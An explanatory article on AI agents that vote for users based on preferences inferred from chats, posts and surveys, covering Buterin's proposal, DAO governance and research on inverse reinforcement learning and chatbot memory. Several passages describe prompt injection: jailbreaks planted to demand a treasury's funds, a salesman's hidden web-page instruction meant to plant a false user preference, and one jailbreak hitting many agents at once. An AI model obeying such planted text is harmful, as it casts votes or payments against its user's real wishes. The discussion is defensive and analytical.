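# Preference inference from personal data for AI agents that vote and act for a user

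## The proposal to let an AI agent vote on preferences it has inferred

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering mail or making payments. Preference inference from personal data means trying to work out what that person wants from sources such as their posts, chat messages, saved articles and survey answers. If the inference is good enough, the agent could also make decisions in the person's name, and several people have proposed that it should vote on the person's behalf. The proposed uses range from votes on how a crypto project spends its treasury to company elections and local ballots.

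### More votes than anyone can study

Voting takes time, most of it spent reading. In November 2024, a San Francisco voter had ten state propositions and fifteen local measures to decide, besides the candidates. An investor who owns shares in 500 companies, each with a dozen items on its yearly ballot, has 6,000 votes to cast. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), who vote on its funds and rules through blockchain software, have a similar problem. Proposals can come at any time of year, many concern code or finance, and understanding one may mean reading a long forum thread.

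Many DAO members don't vote. Votes are usually weighted by the number of tokens a member holds, so when small holders stay away, the large ones decide. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a small group of these "whales" often determines the results and that investors and founders had soured on DAOs. An agent voting for every small holder would raise turnout, but votes would still be weighted the same way, so a whale with more than half of the tokens would still win every simple majority vote.

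The usual remedy is to hand one's vote to somebody who has the time. Many DAOs have such representatives, and some pay them. *Event Horizon Updates*, a post on the Arbitrum DAO's forum by a project that builds voting agents, accepts that pay keeps these representatives active but argues that it doesn't do the same for the average voter. A member who hands over her vote also gives up control of it. She can usually take it back, but to know when to do so she would have to follow what her representative does, which is the reading she was trying to avoid. Software can help a little by comparing a candidate's past votes and forum posts with the member's own values, and then watching whether the representative keeps to them. Her vote still follows one other person's judgement on everything from software upgrades to salaries.

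### Buterin's proposal and his earlier warning

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a different remedy in a post on X on 21 February 2026. He wrote that the central problem of democratic and decentralised governance is limited human attention, because there are thousands of decisions in many fields and most people have neither the time nor the skill to make them. Delegation, he wrote, leaves supporters with no influence once they have delegated their votes. He proposed that each person have an agent that casts all the necessary votes, using preferences it infers from the person's writing, conversation history and direct statements. When the agent is unsure how the person would vote and convinced the issue is important, it should stop and ask them, and give them the relevant context.

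The agent asks the user only when a vote is important and it is unsure how the user would vote. If it is unsure about a trivial vote, it guesses, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for saving the user's attention. The proposal is weaker on important votes where the agent is confident, because it votes without asking and may be wrong, for example if it relied on a misleading chat log. The rule can only help if the agent tends to be unsure when it is wrong.

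The same post rejected AI as the government, which Buterin called "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong". He wanted many agents, each working for one person, with people still setting the direction. He also wanted better ways to gather what people know before asking them to decide, since averaging badly informed views gives a badly informed result. A personal agent doesn't solve that by itself. If it faithfully copies its user's present opinion, it also copies her ignorance, unless it gives her new information and a chance to react.

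The February post also proposed that personal agents handle decisions that depend on secrets, such as the details of a negotiation, which can't be shared with a large human electorate. Buterin returned to the idea a month later in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026). He imagined an "LLM shadow" of each person, a language model standing in for them, which would enter a sealed computing environment, read the confidential material and output a single decision. Cryptography would stop anything else from leaking out. The person could not check the shadow's reasoning against the material, so the quality of the inferred preferences would matter even more than in an open vote.

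Buterin sounded much less friendly to AI in governance five months before the February post. He wrote on 13 September 2025 that if an AI allocates funding, people will put a jailbreak and a demand for all the money "in as many places as they can", as ForkLog reported in *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. A jailbreak is text that gets a language model to disregard its instructions. Language models are vulnerable because they receive both their instructions and the material they read as text, and can mistake the material for instructions. Buterin preferred what he calls info finance, in which anyone can enter a model in an open market and a human jury checks samples of the results.

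The two positions are compatible, though the objection to a single AI still partly applies to personal agents. Every applicant for money has a reason to attack a single AI in charge of a treasury. Personal agents spread the authority out, so an attacker who deceives one of them gains only one member's vote. But the agents still have to read proposals written by people who want votes. *Event Horizon Updates* describes feeding forum posts, working-group discussions and video transcripts into the model, after which the agent can handle both the temperature check (a non-binding poll held before the formal vote) and the vote itself. An outsider can contribute to some of those sources. Buterin complains that the twenty or so leading models are "really more like three", and if most agents run on the same few models, one well-made jailbreak may work on thousands of them at once.

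He also advises limiting agents' authority. In his example, a user gives an agent a private key, the secret code that controls a crypto account, and tells it to pay for a coffee, but something on the internet might trick it into paying for much more. The user should decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone and which need confirmation from a human or an independent model. For voting, that could mean letting the agent vote freely on small grants but requiring the user's approval for any change to the rules.

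A more basic objection is that voting agents make elections harder to verify. Nathan Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, separates deterministic mechanisms, which always turn the same inputs into the same outputs, from nondeterministic ones, such as a judge's rulings. A majority election is deterministic because 51 percent always wins, and anyone can check the count. Schneider had assumed that online self-government needs deterministic software at its foundation, but writes that the progress of AI agents has reluctantly made him doubt this. A voting agent leaves the count deterministic but adds a nondeterministic step before it. Everyone can verify that the agent voted yes, but it is much harder to verify that its user wanted yes, and a user who checks every vote saves very little time.

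*Event Horizon Updates* concedes that an agent which represents its human with 100% accuracy is likely impossible. An imperfect agent could still be an improvement, because the alternative for most members is no vote at all or a vote cast by a representative who has never heard of them. An agent could be wrong fairly often and still do better than that, as long as different agents make different errors. If many agents err in favor of the same outcome, their errors add up across the electorate and can change the result.

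### Earlier versions of the idea

César Hidalgo, a physicist then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed something very similar in a 2018 TED talk, and the idea became known as augmented democracy. He wanted to replace politicians as middlemen with software. Each citizen would have a software representative, trained on data the citizen chose to share, which would predict how the citizen would vote on each bill. Citizens would pick the algorithm from an open market, and could let the representative vote by itself or make the final decision themselves. Hidalgo, like Buterin, thought that direct democracy fails because nobody has enough attention to read every bill. But in 2018 he had no good way to predict votes from the data. Someone's reading habits and personality test results are little help in predicting their vote on a water rights bill. Language models can read both the person's own words and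 the bill, which is the main reason the proposal has come back.

In the shareholder version of the proposal, an AI agent would direct votes that fund managers normally cast for the millions of people who own shares through funds. Investors may disagree with the manager, and with each other, about more than returns. Some, for example, would accept a lower profit from an oil company in exchange for lower emissions. Some large managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, now let certain investors choose from a short menu of voting policies. An AI shareholder representative would replace that menu by learning an investor's views on matters such as executive pay or emissions, applying them to every item on every ballot, and directing the investor's portion of the fund's votes. The fund could then split its votes in proportion. This is in some ways easier than voting in politics, since ballot items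 repeat from company to company and a handful of answers might cover most of them. It is harder in another way, because many investors have never formed a view on, say, the re-election of an audit committee, which leaves the agent no preference to infer.

### Ana's vote and the terms it needs

Ana, a hypothetical user, belongs to a housing co-operative with 80 flats. The board proposes to spend €480,000 of the reserves, or €6,000 per flat, on replacing the gas boilers with heat pumps. Members vote yes or no by Friday. Ana is busy and has authorised her AI agent to vote for her. She has never told it how to vote on this proposal, but the agent can read two years of their chats, her posts on the co-operative's forum, the articles she has saved, and her answers to a survey on repairs.

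Each of these items is a *record*, meaning any item of personal data the agent reads about its user. One record is a January chat message in which Ana complains about her gas bill. From the records, the agent builds and stores an account of her, called her *profile*, which might contain the line "worried about heating costs".

A *preference* is a person's ranking of concrete options. Ana, for example, ranks a yes vote on the heat pumps above a no vote. A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake. Ana cares that her older neighbours can afford to stay in the building. A *belief* is something a person thinks is true, for example that a heat pump would cut each flat's energy costs by €600 a year.

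Preferences depend on beliefs as well as values, so a preference can change even when the values behind it don't. A saving of €600 a year recovers the €6,000 in ten years, well within the life of a typical heat pump, so Ana's concern for her neighbours is a reason to vote yes. If she believes the saving is only €200 a year, she will expect recovery to take thirty years, by which time the pump will probably have worn out, and the same concern becomes a reason to vote no. An agent that stores only "Ana is against heat pumps", without her reason, will go on voting no after she has learned the right figure.

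The agent's role also matters. Political theorists have long distinguished two kinds of representative, often citing Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, in which he claimed the right to follow his own judgement. A *delegate* votes as the person would vote now, while a *trustee* votes for what it judges to be in the person's interest. If Ana believes the €200 figure and the engineers' report supports €600, a delegate votes no and a trustee votes yes. (DAOs call both kinds delegates.) Buterin's agent is a delegate in the theorists' sense, because its task is to vote as its user would. It departs slightly from that role when it supplies context with a question, since Ana may read the engineers' report and change her mind.

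### Five steps from records to a vote

An agent of this kind goes through five steps, whatever software it runs on.

1. It collects records. Ana's agent gathers the chats, forum posts, saved articles and survey answers that she has let it read. Whatever is missing here stays missing later: if she talks about the building only with her neighbours on the stairs, the agent has no access to it.

2. It builds a profile. Two years of text is a lot to go through for every vote, so the agent typically condenses it into notes, or stores it in a form it can search. A joke may turn into an opinion at this point, and an opinion from two years ago into a permanent trait.

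3. It predicts the choice. The agent combines the profile with the text of the proposal and estimates which option Ana would choose. The profile together with the rule that turns it into a predicted choice is the *preference model*. If the agent puts the chance of a yes at 55 percent and the sum at stake is large, Buterin's rule would have it ask her.

4. It casts the vote, within whatever limits Ana has set. Up to this point a mistake costs nothing. Once voting has closed, she may have no way of correcting it.

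5. It updates the profile with what has happened since, such as a correction from Ana or a new post. The agent should store its own vote as a guess. If it stores the vote as something Ana said, the next prediction will treat the guess as evidence, and one mistake can support itself for years.

Many errors can start at the first step and carry into the later ones. A *contaminated record* is one that doesn't reflect what the user wants in the way the agent assumes, whether by accident or by design. It may come from someone else, as when Ana's brother borrows her tablet and asks the agent about grants for new gas boilers. It may be insincere, as when Ana praises the plan on the forum to stay on good terms with the chair of the board. It may rest on a false belief, as when she writes an angry post after reading an invented story that heat pumps stop working in frost. An outsider may also have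 planted it, as when a boiler salesman hides an instruction in a web page for any agent that reads it to remember that its user opposes heat pumps.

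## How evidence about a person becomes an estimate of what they want

Before an agent can learn anything from a record, it needs an *observation model*, which is an assumption about how likely a person is to write or do something, given what they want. Suppose Ana praises the heat pump plan in a message. How much her agent should conclude from this depends on how often members who want heat pumps write such things, and how often members who don't want them do the same. The agent sees what Ana wrote and has to infer what she wants, so it uses the observation model in reverse, much as a doctor who knows how often flu causes a fever can work back from a fever to the chance of flu.

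### The choice rule

The most common observation model treats behaviour as a choice that usually, but not always, goes to the option the person prefers. For a yes-or-no vote it looks like this:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U(yes) − U(no))))

P(yes) is the probability that the person votes yes, and exp is the exponential function. U stands for utility, a number for how much the person wants an option. The number b measures how consistently they pick the option they want more. If Ana is indifferent, the rule gives a 50 percent chance that she votes yes. When b is 1, that chance is 75 percent if the utility of yes is 1.1 higher than the utility of no, and 90 percent if it is 2.2 higher. If b is zero, the chance is 50 percent whatever she wants, and as b grows, the chance that she votes for the option she wants more approaches 100 percent.

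The rule captures the fact that people make more mistakes when they care less about the difference between the options. Researchers call it the logistic rule, or Boltzmann rationality when there are more than two options. The rule uses the utility of each option as Ana understands it, which depends on both what she values and what she believes about the savings.

### Ana's four messages

Say the agent starts with no idea how Ana would vote, which makes the odds even, or 1 to 1. It assumes that supporters of the plan who write about it write a supportive message 75 percent of the time and an opposed one 25 percent of the time, and that opponents do the reverse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

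new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if she supports the plan ÷ chance of the record if she opposes it)

For a supportive message, the fraction is 75 divided by 25, so each one triples the odds. Each opposed message divides them by three. Ana has written three supportive messages and one opposed, so her odds go from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, then back down to 9. The order of the messages doesn't change the final odds. Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90 percent.

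The starting odds affect the estimate. If the agent knows that only 30 percent of the co-operative's members support the plan, it should start at odds of 3 to 7. The same four messages then raise the odds to 27 to 7, or a probability of about 79 percent.

Multiplying the odds like this also treats each message as fresh evidence. If Ana wrote all three supportive messages on one evening, after the same presentation by the board, they may be worth little more than one. Counted as one, they cancel against the opposed message and the agent is back at 50 percent. An agent that reads two years of chats will meet a lot of repetition, and if it counts every repeat in full it will become far too confident. (The calculation also takes for granted that Ana wrote all four messages and meant them.)

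### Statements, corrections and choices as one kind of evidence

Besides messages for or against something, Ana's records include her edits to the agent's drafts, the suggestions she ignored and her survey answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to treat all such behaviour alike. They worked with robots and observed that people reveal what they want in many ways besides giving orders, such as pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

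For each kind of behaviour, the method needs the set of options the person was choosing from, including things they could have done but didn't, and a translation of each option into an outcome the person might want more or less. When someone switches off a robot, the options are to press the button, which makes the robot stand still, or to leave it alone, which lets the robot do whatever it was about to do. The robot can infer that the person prefers it to stand still. Similarly, the spoken instruction "Do not go over the water" translates into all the routes that avoid the water, and the person chose that sentence over others they could have spoken. The choice rule gives the probability of each option given what the person might want, and Bayes' rule uses those probabilities to infer what they want from the option they chose.

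Ana's agent could treat her edits as choices. If it drafts a forum post calling the heat pumps "overdue" and she changes the word to "expensive", she has chosen her version over the draft, and presumably over many other possible edits. Silence can also be a choice. If the agent sends her a notice that it plans to vote yes and she does nothing, she may have chosen not to object, but her silence is evidence only if she read the notice.

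The weak point is the set of options, which the agent often has to guess. Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. Suppose the survey on repairs asked whether to patch the old gas boilers or buy new ones, and Ana ticked new ones. An agent that stores only her answer might conclude that she prefers gas to heat pumps, even though the survey didn't offer heat pumps. A choice also can't reveal how someone feels about a feature that all the options share. In one of the paper's examples, a person compares two routes for a robot, one across a rug and one around it. Both routes end at the same goal, so the comparison shows only how the person feels about crossing the rug. Similarly, Ana's choice between two brands of heat pump isn't evidence that she wants a heat pump.

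This approach gives an agent a principled way to combine very different records. Someone still has to set the numbers for how consistently people choose when they edit a draft, compared with when they tick a box in a hurry.

### What choices cannot reveal

In the choice rule, b and the utilities appear only as a product. If Ana votes yes on plans like this one 75 percent of the time, b times the utility gap is 1.1. The gap could be 1.1 with b at 1, or 2.2 with b at 0.5, because doubling the utilities and halving b leaves every prediction unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, or cares half as much and chooses twice as consistently.

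Comparing topics can show how much Ana cares about one relative to another, provided that she is equally consistent on both. If she votes for bicycle sheds 90 percent of the time, the product for bicycle sheds is 2.2, twice the product for heat pumps, so she cares twice as much about the sheds. But her choices alone don't show how much she cares in absolute terms. Buterin's rule has the agent stop and ask when an issue is important, so the agent would have to judge importance by something else, such as the €6,000 per flat or Ana's own statement that she cares.

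The product is also 1.1 if both b and Ana's utilities change sign. She would then dislike heat pumps but keep voting for them by mistake, because a negative b means she consistently picks the option she wants less. Her votes could never contradict this explanation.

### Goals and errors

Nobody would believe the upside-down account of Ana, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that nothing in a person's behaviour rules out such an account. The paper splits a person into a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The question is whether an observer who sees only the behaviour can recover the goal from it.

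Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour regardless. So every goal fits everything Ana has ever done. More data would not solve this, because the argument holds even if an observer knows exactly how she would act in every situation. Using a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, they also show that whatever an agent does based on the goal it has inferred, some possible goal makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

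The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is how scientists avoid absurd theories that happen to fit the data. The second part of the paper tries to close off this reply. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given goal and planner, and they point to three absurd accounts with very short programs:

- Ana wants nothing at all, and simply behaves as she does.
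- Ana wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- Ana wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Once a program can produce Ana's behaviour, a few extra lines can turn it into any of these absurd accounts, so they are all nearly as short as the shortest account possible. A sensible account, in which she cares about her neighbours and sometimes misjudges costs, must also describe her biases in detail. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper adds that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that thousands of years of trying have produced no simple recipe for separating goals from errors. It concludes that the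 sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would reject it.

This step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, and their reasons don't quite establish it. They show that a sensible account of Ana is long, but each absurd account also has to contain a program that produces all of her complicated behaviour. The shortest such program might well work by computing what she wants and how she tries to get it. The absurd accounts would then contain the sensible one and be slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity would pick the right answer. The best defence of the conjecture is that a sensible account also specifies which of Ana's actions are mistakes. A program that produces both her behaviour and a list of her mistakes can't be shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, but it could be about the same length if the list follows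 easily from the way the behaviour arises. Nobody has shown whether it does.

The argument does hold when the signs are reversed. "Pick the option with the highest score" and "pick the option with the lowest score" are equally long instructions, and negating the scores takes no more code. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Ana seeks what she wants or the opposite.

An agent can settle that question by assuming only that Ana generally tries to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they concern what counts as acting sensibly and no observation can establish them. They don't think the situation is hopeless, because people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Other modest assumptions are that Ana wants much the same things on Tuesday as on Monday, and that her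 wishes resemble those of other people in her position. When she writes "I voted too quickly last time", the agent can take this as evidence of a mistake.

How much the argument matters depends on the agent's role. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything Ana would do, including how she would vote on Friday. A delegate could then cast that vote without knowing which of her votes are errors, but a trustee would need to know. In practice, a delegate has only four messages and no vote, so it needs assumptions to infer her vote from the messages.

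### What happens when the observation model is wrong

Any observation model simple enough to use will be wrong about people in some respects. For example, if supporters write supportive messages only 60 percent of the time, and opponents 40 percent, each of Ana's four messages multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. The final odds are then 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69 percent instead of 90 percent. An agent with the wrong figure might vote when it should have asked her first.

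Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various irrational habits and inferred their goals using either the right model of the habit or the ordinary choice rule. Using the wrong model made the inferences far worse than the habit did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the better one is out of sight. Under the ordinary choice rule, this implies that the nearby reward is almost as good. Similarly, Ana might renew a gas contract because she is thinking only of this winter. An agent that assumes she is weighing up twenty years of bills would conclude that she likes gas.

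*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the mathematical study of how to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors are harmless for the standard observation models. For the choice rule, the only harmless error is a wrong value of b, which still lets the agent rank all of a person's options correctly. If the agent only needs to find the person's best option, which is enough for a vote, it can be wrong about much more. It will find that option as long as the person is more likely to take it than any other, whatever the exact pattern of their slips. If the model assumes that people never slip, no error is harmless.

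This is good support for the idea that modest assumptions are enough, but the proofs concern an agent with unlimited data. With only four messages, a wrong b still changes the agent's confidence, as the drop from 90 to 69 percent shows. The proofs also require the agent to be right about what the person's actions lead to and how much the person discounts the future.

A slightly wrong discount rate can be a serious problem. For example, Ana might value €100 next year at €96 today, while her agent assumes she values it at €95.

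1. Imagine a second Ana with the same goals and one oddity. A yes vote gives her a thrill worth €95,000 today and a regret worth €100,000 in a year's time.

2. By the agent's figures, next year's regret is worth €95,000 today. The thrill and the regret cancel, so the agent expects both women to behave in exactly the same way.

3. No record can therefore help the agent decide between them, and it may settle on the odd one.

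4. By Ana's own figures, the regret is worth €96,000 today, which is €1,000 more than the thrill. If the real Ana prefers yes by €500, the goals that the agent has given her favor no by €500.

However small the error, a large enough oddity can reverse the result. If the agent assumes €95.90, a thrill of €959,000 and a regret of €1,000,000 again cancel under the agent's figures but differ by €1,000 under Ana's.

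A small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a large error in the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), having presumed otherwise in 2022. They measured the error in the inferred goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true goals rank every possible plan in the same order. If the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. They proved the same for errors about what a person's actions lead to.

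Skalse and Abate also showed that tiny inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred preferences. The simplest case is a person who hardly cares about the outcome. With b at 1, a woman who prefers yes by 0.01 votes yes 50.25 percent of the time, and one who prefers no by 0.01 votes yes 49.75 percent of the time. It would take roughly 40,000 votes to tell them apart. Their error scale ignores how strongly a person feels, so mistaking one woman for the other counts as the worst possible error. In an actual vote the mistake would do little harm, because neither woman minds much which side wins.

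Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they first prove that a person's behaviour can almost match the agent's model and still lead the agent to infer wildly wrong goals. The proof needs a very contrived person. For example, opponents of heat pumps would have to write just as the model predicts, except for an unusual tendency to use the exact sentences that the agent happened to read.

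Hong and colleagues then rule out such people by assuming, roughly, that behaviour responds smoothly to goals. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred goals is at most 2/c times the error in the observation model, where c measures how quickly the model's fit worsens away from the best estimate. Halving the model's error therefore halves this limit. Hong and colleagues also derive similar limits for people who discount the future too heavily or misjudge the effects of their actions.

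Researchers tested how errors in the assumed model of a player affect estimates of what the player wants. They used simulated players in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then inferred where the players were trying to land, first assuming a near-perfect player and then adjusting that assumption step by step towards the imitation. The estimate of the landing spot improved as the assumed player became more human, and small errors in the model never caused very large errors in the estimate.

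The two groups seem to contradict each other on the discount rate because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of goals fits the data best, which excludes the second Ana. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that Hong and colleagues leave the smoothness condition largely unexamined. The Lunar Lander experiment avoids the first difficulty because the unknown goal was a single number, the position of the pad. It also pooled all ten players, so it didn't test whether the method can recover what one individual wants.

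An agent like Ana's should therefore consider only a short list of plausible goals. If the list covers her bills, her neighbours, the climate, the disruption of building work and little else, the agent will never consider that she might get thrills worth €95,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the goals may fix the inference, but warn that the list must include the true goals. If Ana's real objection is the noise of the pumps, and noise isn't on the list, her agent will attribute her messages to something else.

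### Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

An agent built on a language model doesn't normally do any of these calculations. It reads the records, or notes made from them, and produces an answer. Testing is needed to find out whether the answer shifts by the right amount with each new record.

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models infer a user's preferences from flight choices. They simulated users with fixed preferences about features such as price and number of stops. In each of five rounds, a model saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user wanted. A program that applies Bayes' rule improves steadily because every round reveals more about the user. The language models improved much less, and most of them gained little after the first round.

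The researchers then trained language models to copy the Bayesian program's guesses, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds, when it had little evidence. This worked better than training them on the correct answers. A likely reason is that the program's guesses show how to guess sensibly from little evidence, while the correct answer depends on information that was not yet available. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and products, tasks they had not been trained on.

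Models seem to do better when the problem is simpler. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta et al., 2025) tested language models on predicting the flips of a biased coin. The models updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their error came from a poor starting guess. The link between the evidence and the answer is obvious with a coin, but a model that recommends flights has to work out what each choice reveals about the user. Ana's agent has that harder problem and may also start from a poor guess. If it starts at odds of 9 to 1 against heat pumps, her four messages bring it only to even odds.

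Both experiments also used cleaner evidence than an agent will find in Ana's chats. The simulated travellers had fixed preferences, and the researchers knew the right answer in every round. Newer language models may update better than the ones in these studies, but a designer doesn't have to rely on that. The language model can label each message as supportive or opposed, which it is good at, and a few lines of ordinary code can multiply the odds. The code still needs figures like the 75 and 25 percent. The co-operative could estimate them from past proposals by checking how often members who voted yes had written in favor beforehand.

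## What writings and chat logs reveal about a person's values

Ana's four messages about heat pumps were easy to count, but two years of her chats contain thousands of messages, most of them about recipes, train times and work. The agent condenses these into a much shorter profile, and it can use only what the profile keeps.

### From messages to memory entries

Suppose Ana wrote in January, "My gas bill was €190 this month, and Mrs Costa upstairs has stopped heating her bedroom." A language model extracts a claim about her from the message, such as "worried about heating costs". The agent saves the claim as a memory entry, usually a sentence or two, or merges it into a running summary. When the heat pump vote comes up, the agent puts the whole summary, or the entries that look relevant, into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers.

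Each step loses information. Extraction has dropped Mrs Costa, so the agent no longer has a record that Ana worries about a neighbour as well as her own bill. Storage often drops dates and repetition, so three supportive messages from one evening and three from different months may both become "supports heat pumps", and the agent can't tell how much evidence there was. Selection can miss the right entry because search tools retrieve text that resembles the question, and the board's proposal mentions pumps and reserves but not cold bedrooms.

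*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, the information a system keeps available, from the user model, the information it uses in a particular decision. A stored preference may never reach the system's context, and one that does may not change the answer. An agent could therefore cast the wrong vote for a user even if everything in its memory about her is correct.

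Extraction can also add things that the user never said. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of the 2,050 memory entries in these histories without any sign that the user had asked it to. But even in the conversations that produced an entry, only about 9 percent of the user's messages triggered one.

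Dash and colleagues describe 84 percent of the entries as directly grounded in what users wrote, but that figure comes from counting how many of an entry's words also occur in the user's history. By that measure, "Ana dislikes heat pumps" scores 75 percent against the message "My brother dislikes heat pumps". In a better test, the researchers had a language model judge whether each entry followed from the history. The model rated 77 percent of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9 percent may be accurate, because the model couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Other entries inferred too much. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend.

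The kinds of claim an assistant keeps also matter for voting. About half of the entries contained something about the user's state of mind. Of these, 73 percent recorded a desire (which includes preferences and goals) and only 11 percent recorded a belief. If Ana's agent follows the same pattern, it will tend to keep "doesn't want heat pumps" and drop the belief about savings that led her to that view.

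A designer could instead have the model write a short description of what Ana cares about, which *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) calls a value profile. Ana's might read, "Wants the building to stay affordable for older residents. Cares about the climate." She could check that in a few seconds, and the agent could apply it to new proposals. But the description leaves out what she believes about the savings and how she would vote if affordability and the climate conflicted.

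### Training a model on someone's text

A developer could also train the model further on everything Ana has written. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, until it gets better at predicting her next word. Adding text to the model's context doesn't change the weights.

In the essay *Guardian Angels*, Gwern argues for continued training on a user's data and dismisses the memory features of current chatbots as "laughably simplistic" snippets recording facts such as the user's city. Gwern argues that a context window, the most text a model can take in at once, is too small for a lifetime of reading and correspondence, and that searching the rest doesn't help when the agent can't identify what to search for. Gwern adds that a model that only reads about a user in its context mostly matches them to patterns it learned earlier, so it may do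 badly with someone unusual. With continued training, a correction from the user could also have a lasting effect.

Gwern has founded a startup to build such models, but the case for them rests largely on argument and personal experience, and some of that experience weakens the case. Gwern reports that a leading chatbot of 2026 understands "Gwern" less well than GPT-3 did in 2020, despite having access to far more of Gwern's writing. The essay attributes this to the later training that gives chatbots a fixed assistant personality. If that is right, including someone's text in the training data is not enough to make a model think like them.

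Predicting Ana's next word is also an odd goal for a voting agent. Most of her words have nothing to do with her values, so the model would spend much of its training learning her spelling and favourite phrases. If it got her views wrong, she couldn't correct it by finding and deleting a line.

### A month of small talk

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied whether people recognise themselves in what a model infers from their chats. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Each participant chatted with a bot called Day at least six times, and usually eight or more, over several weeks. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a good friend, and their instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on topics such as work, family, hobbies and dinner. They also filled in a standard 57-question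 survey covering 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature.

In the long interviews that followed, participants first explored a map of the topics in their chats, along with the model's reasoning and the messages behind it. They then read four AI-written answers to each of five questions and rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them, without knowing how the researchers had produced it. One answer drew on the chats, one on the participant's survey scores, and one on random values, while the fourth was meant to express the opposite of the participant's views. Two questions were the same for everyone, and participants wrote the other three themselves.

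| Basis of the answer | What the wealthy owe society | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers based on chats clearly beat the random ones, so participants did recognise something of themselves. But answers based on 19 survey scores did nearly as well, and slightly better on wealth. Yun and colleagues point out that the ratings also mix opinion with style. A model that has read someone's chats can copy their phrasing, which may explain part of its small lead over the survey-based answers.

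By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 18 thought the topic map was accurate. These figures measure what people believe about the AI's accuracy, and the AI's explanations can influence that belief. For example, one man had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6 in the survey, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading its explanation, he decided that the model was right and that he didn't really think about it. We can't tell from his agreement whether he learned something about himself or gave up his own view because the explanation was fluent.

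The study contains some evidence about accuracy. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their survey answers to the one based on their chats. When the model filled in the survey on each participant's behalf, it matched their own answer exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. The second figure is only modest evidence of accuracy, because a program that always answered 4 would have come within one point half the time if participants had used all six points of the scale equally often, and more often if their answers clustered around 4.

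### How guessing the average can look like knowledge

Suppose ten members of Ana's co-operative rate how much they care about the climate, from 1 to 5. Six answer 4, two answer 3 and two answer 5, so the average is 4. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is exactly right six times and one point off four times, so its average error is 0.4. Its predictions don't distinguish the members who care most from those who care least.

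A second model might get the four unusual members exactly right but miss four of the six typical ones by a point. Its average error would also be 0.4, although its predictions capture much of how the members differ. The average error alone can't distinguish the two models.

The same thing can happen in a vote. If 24 of the 80 members support the heat pumps and 56 oppose them, agents that always vote no will be right for 70 percent of the members and wrong for every supporter.

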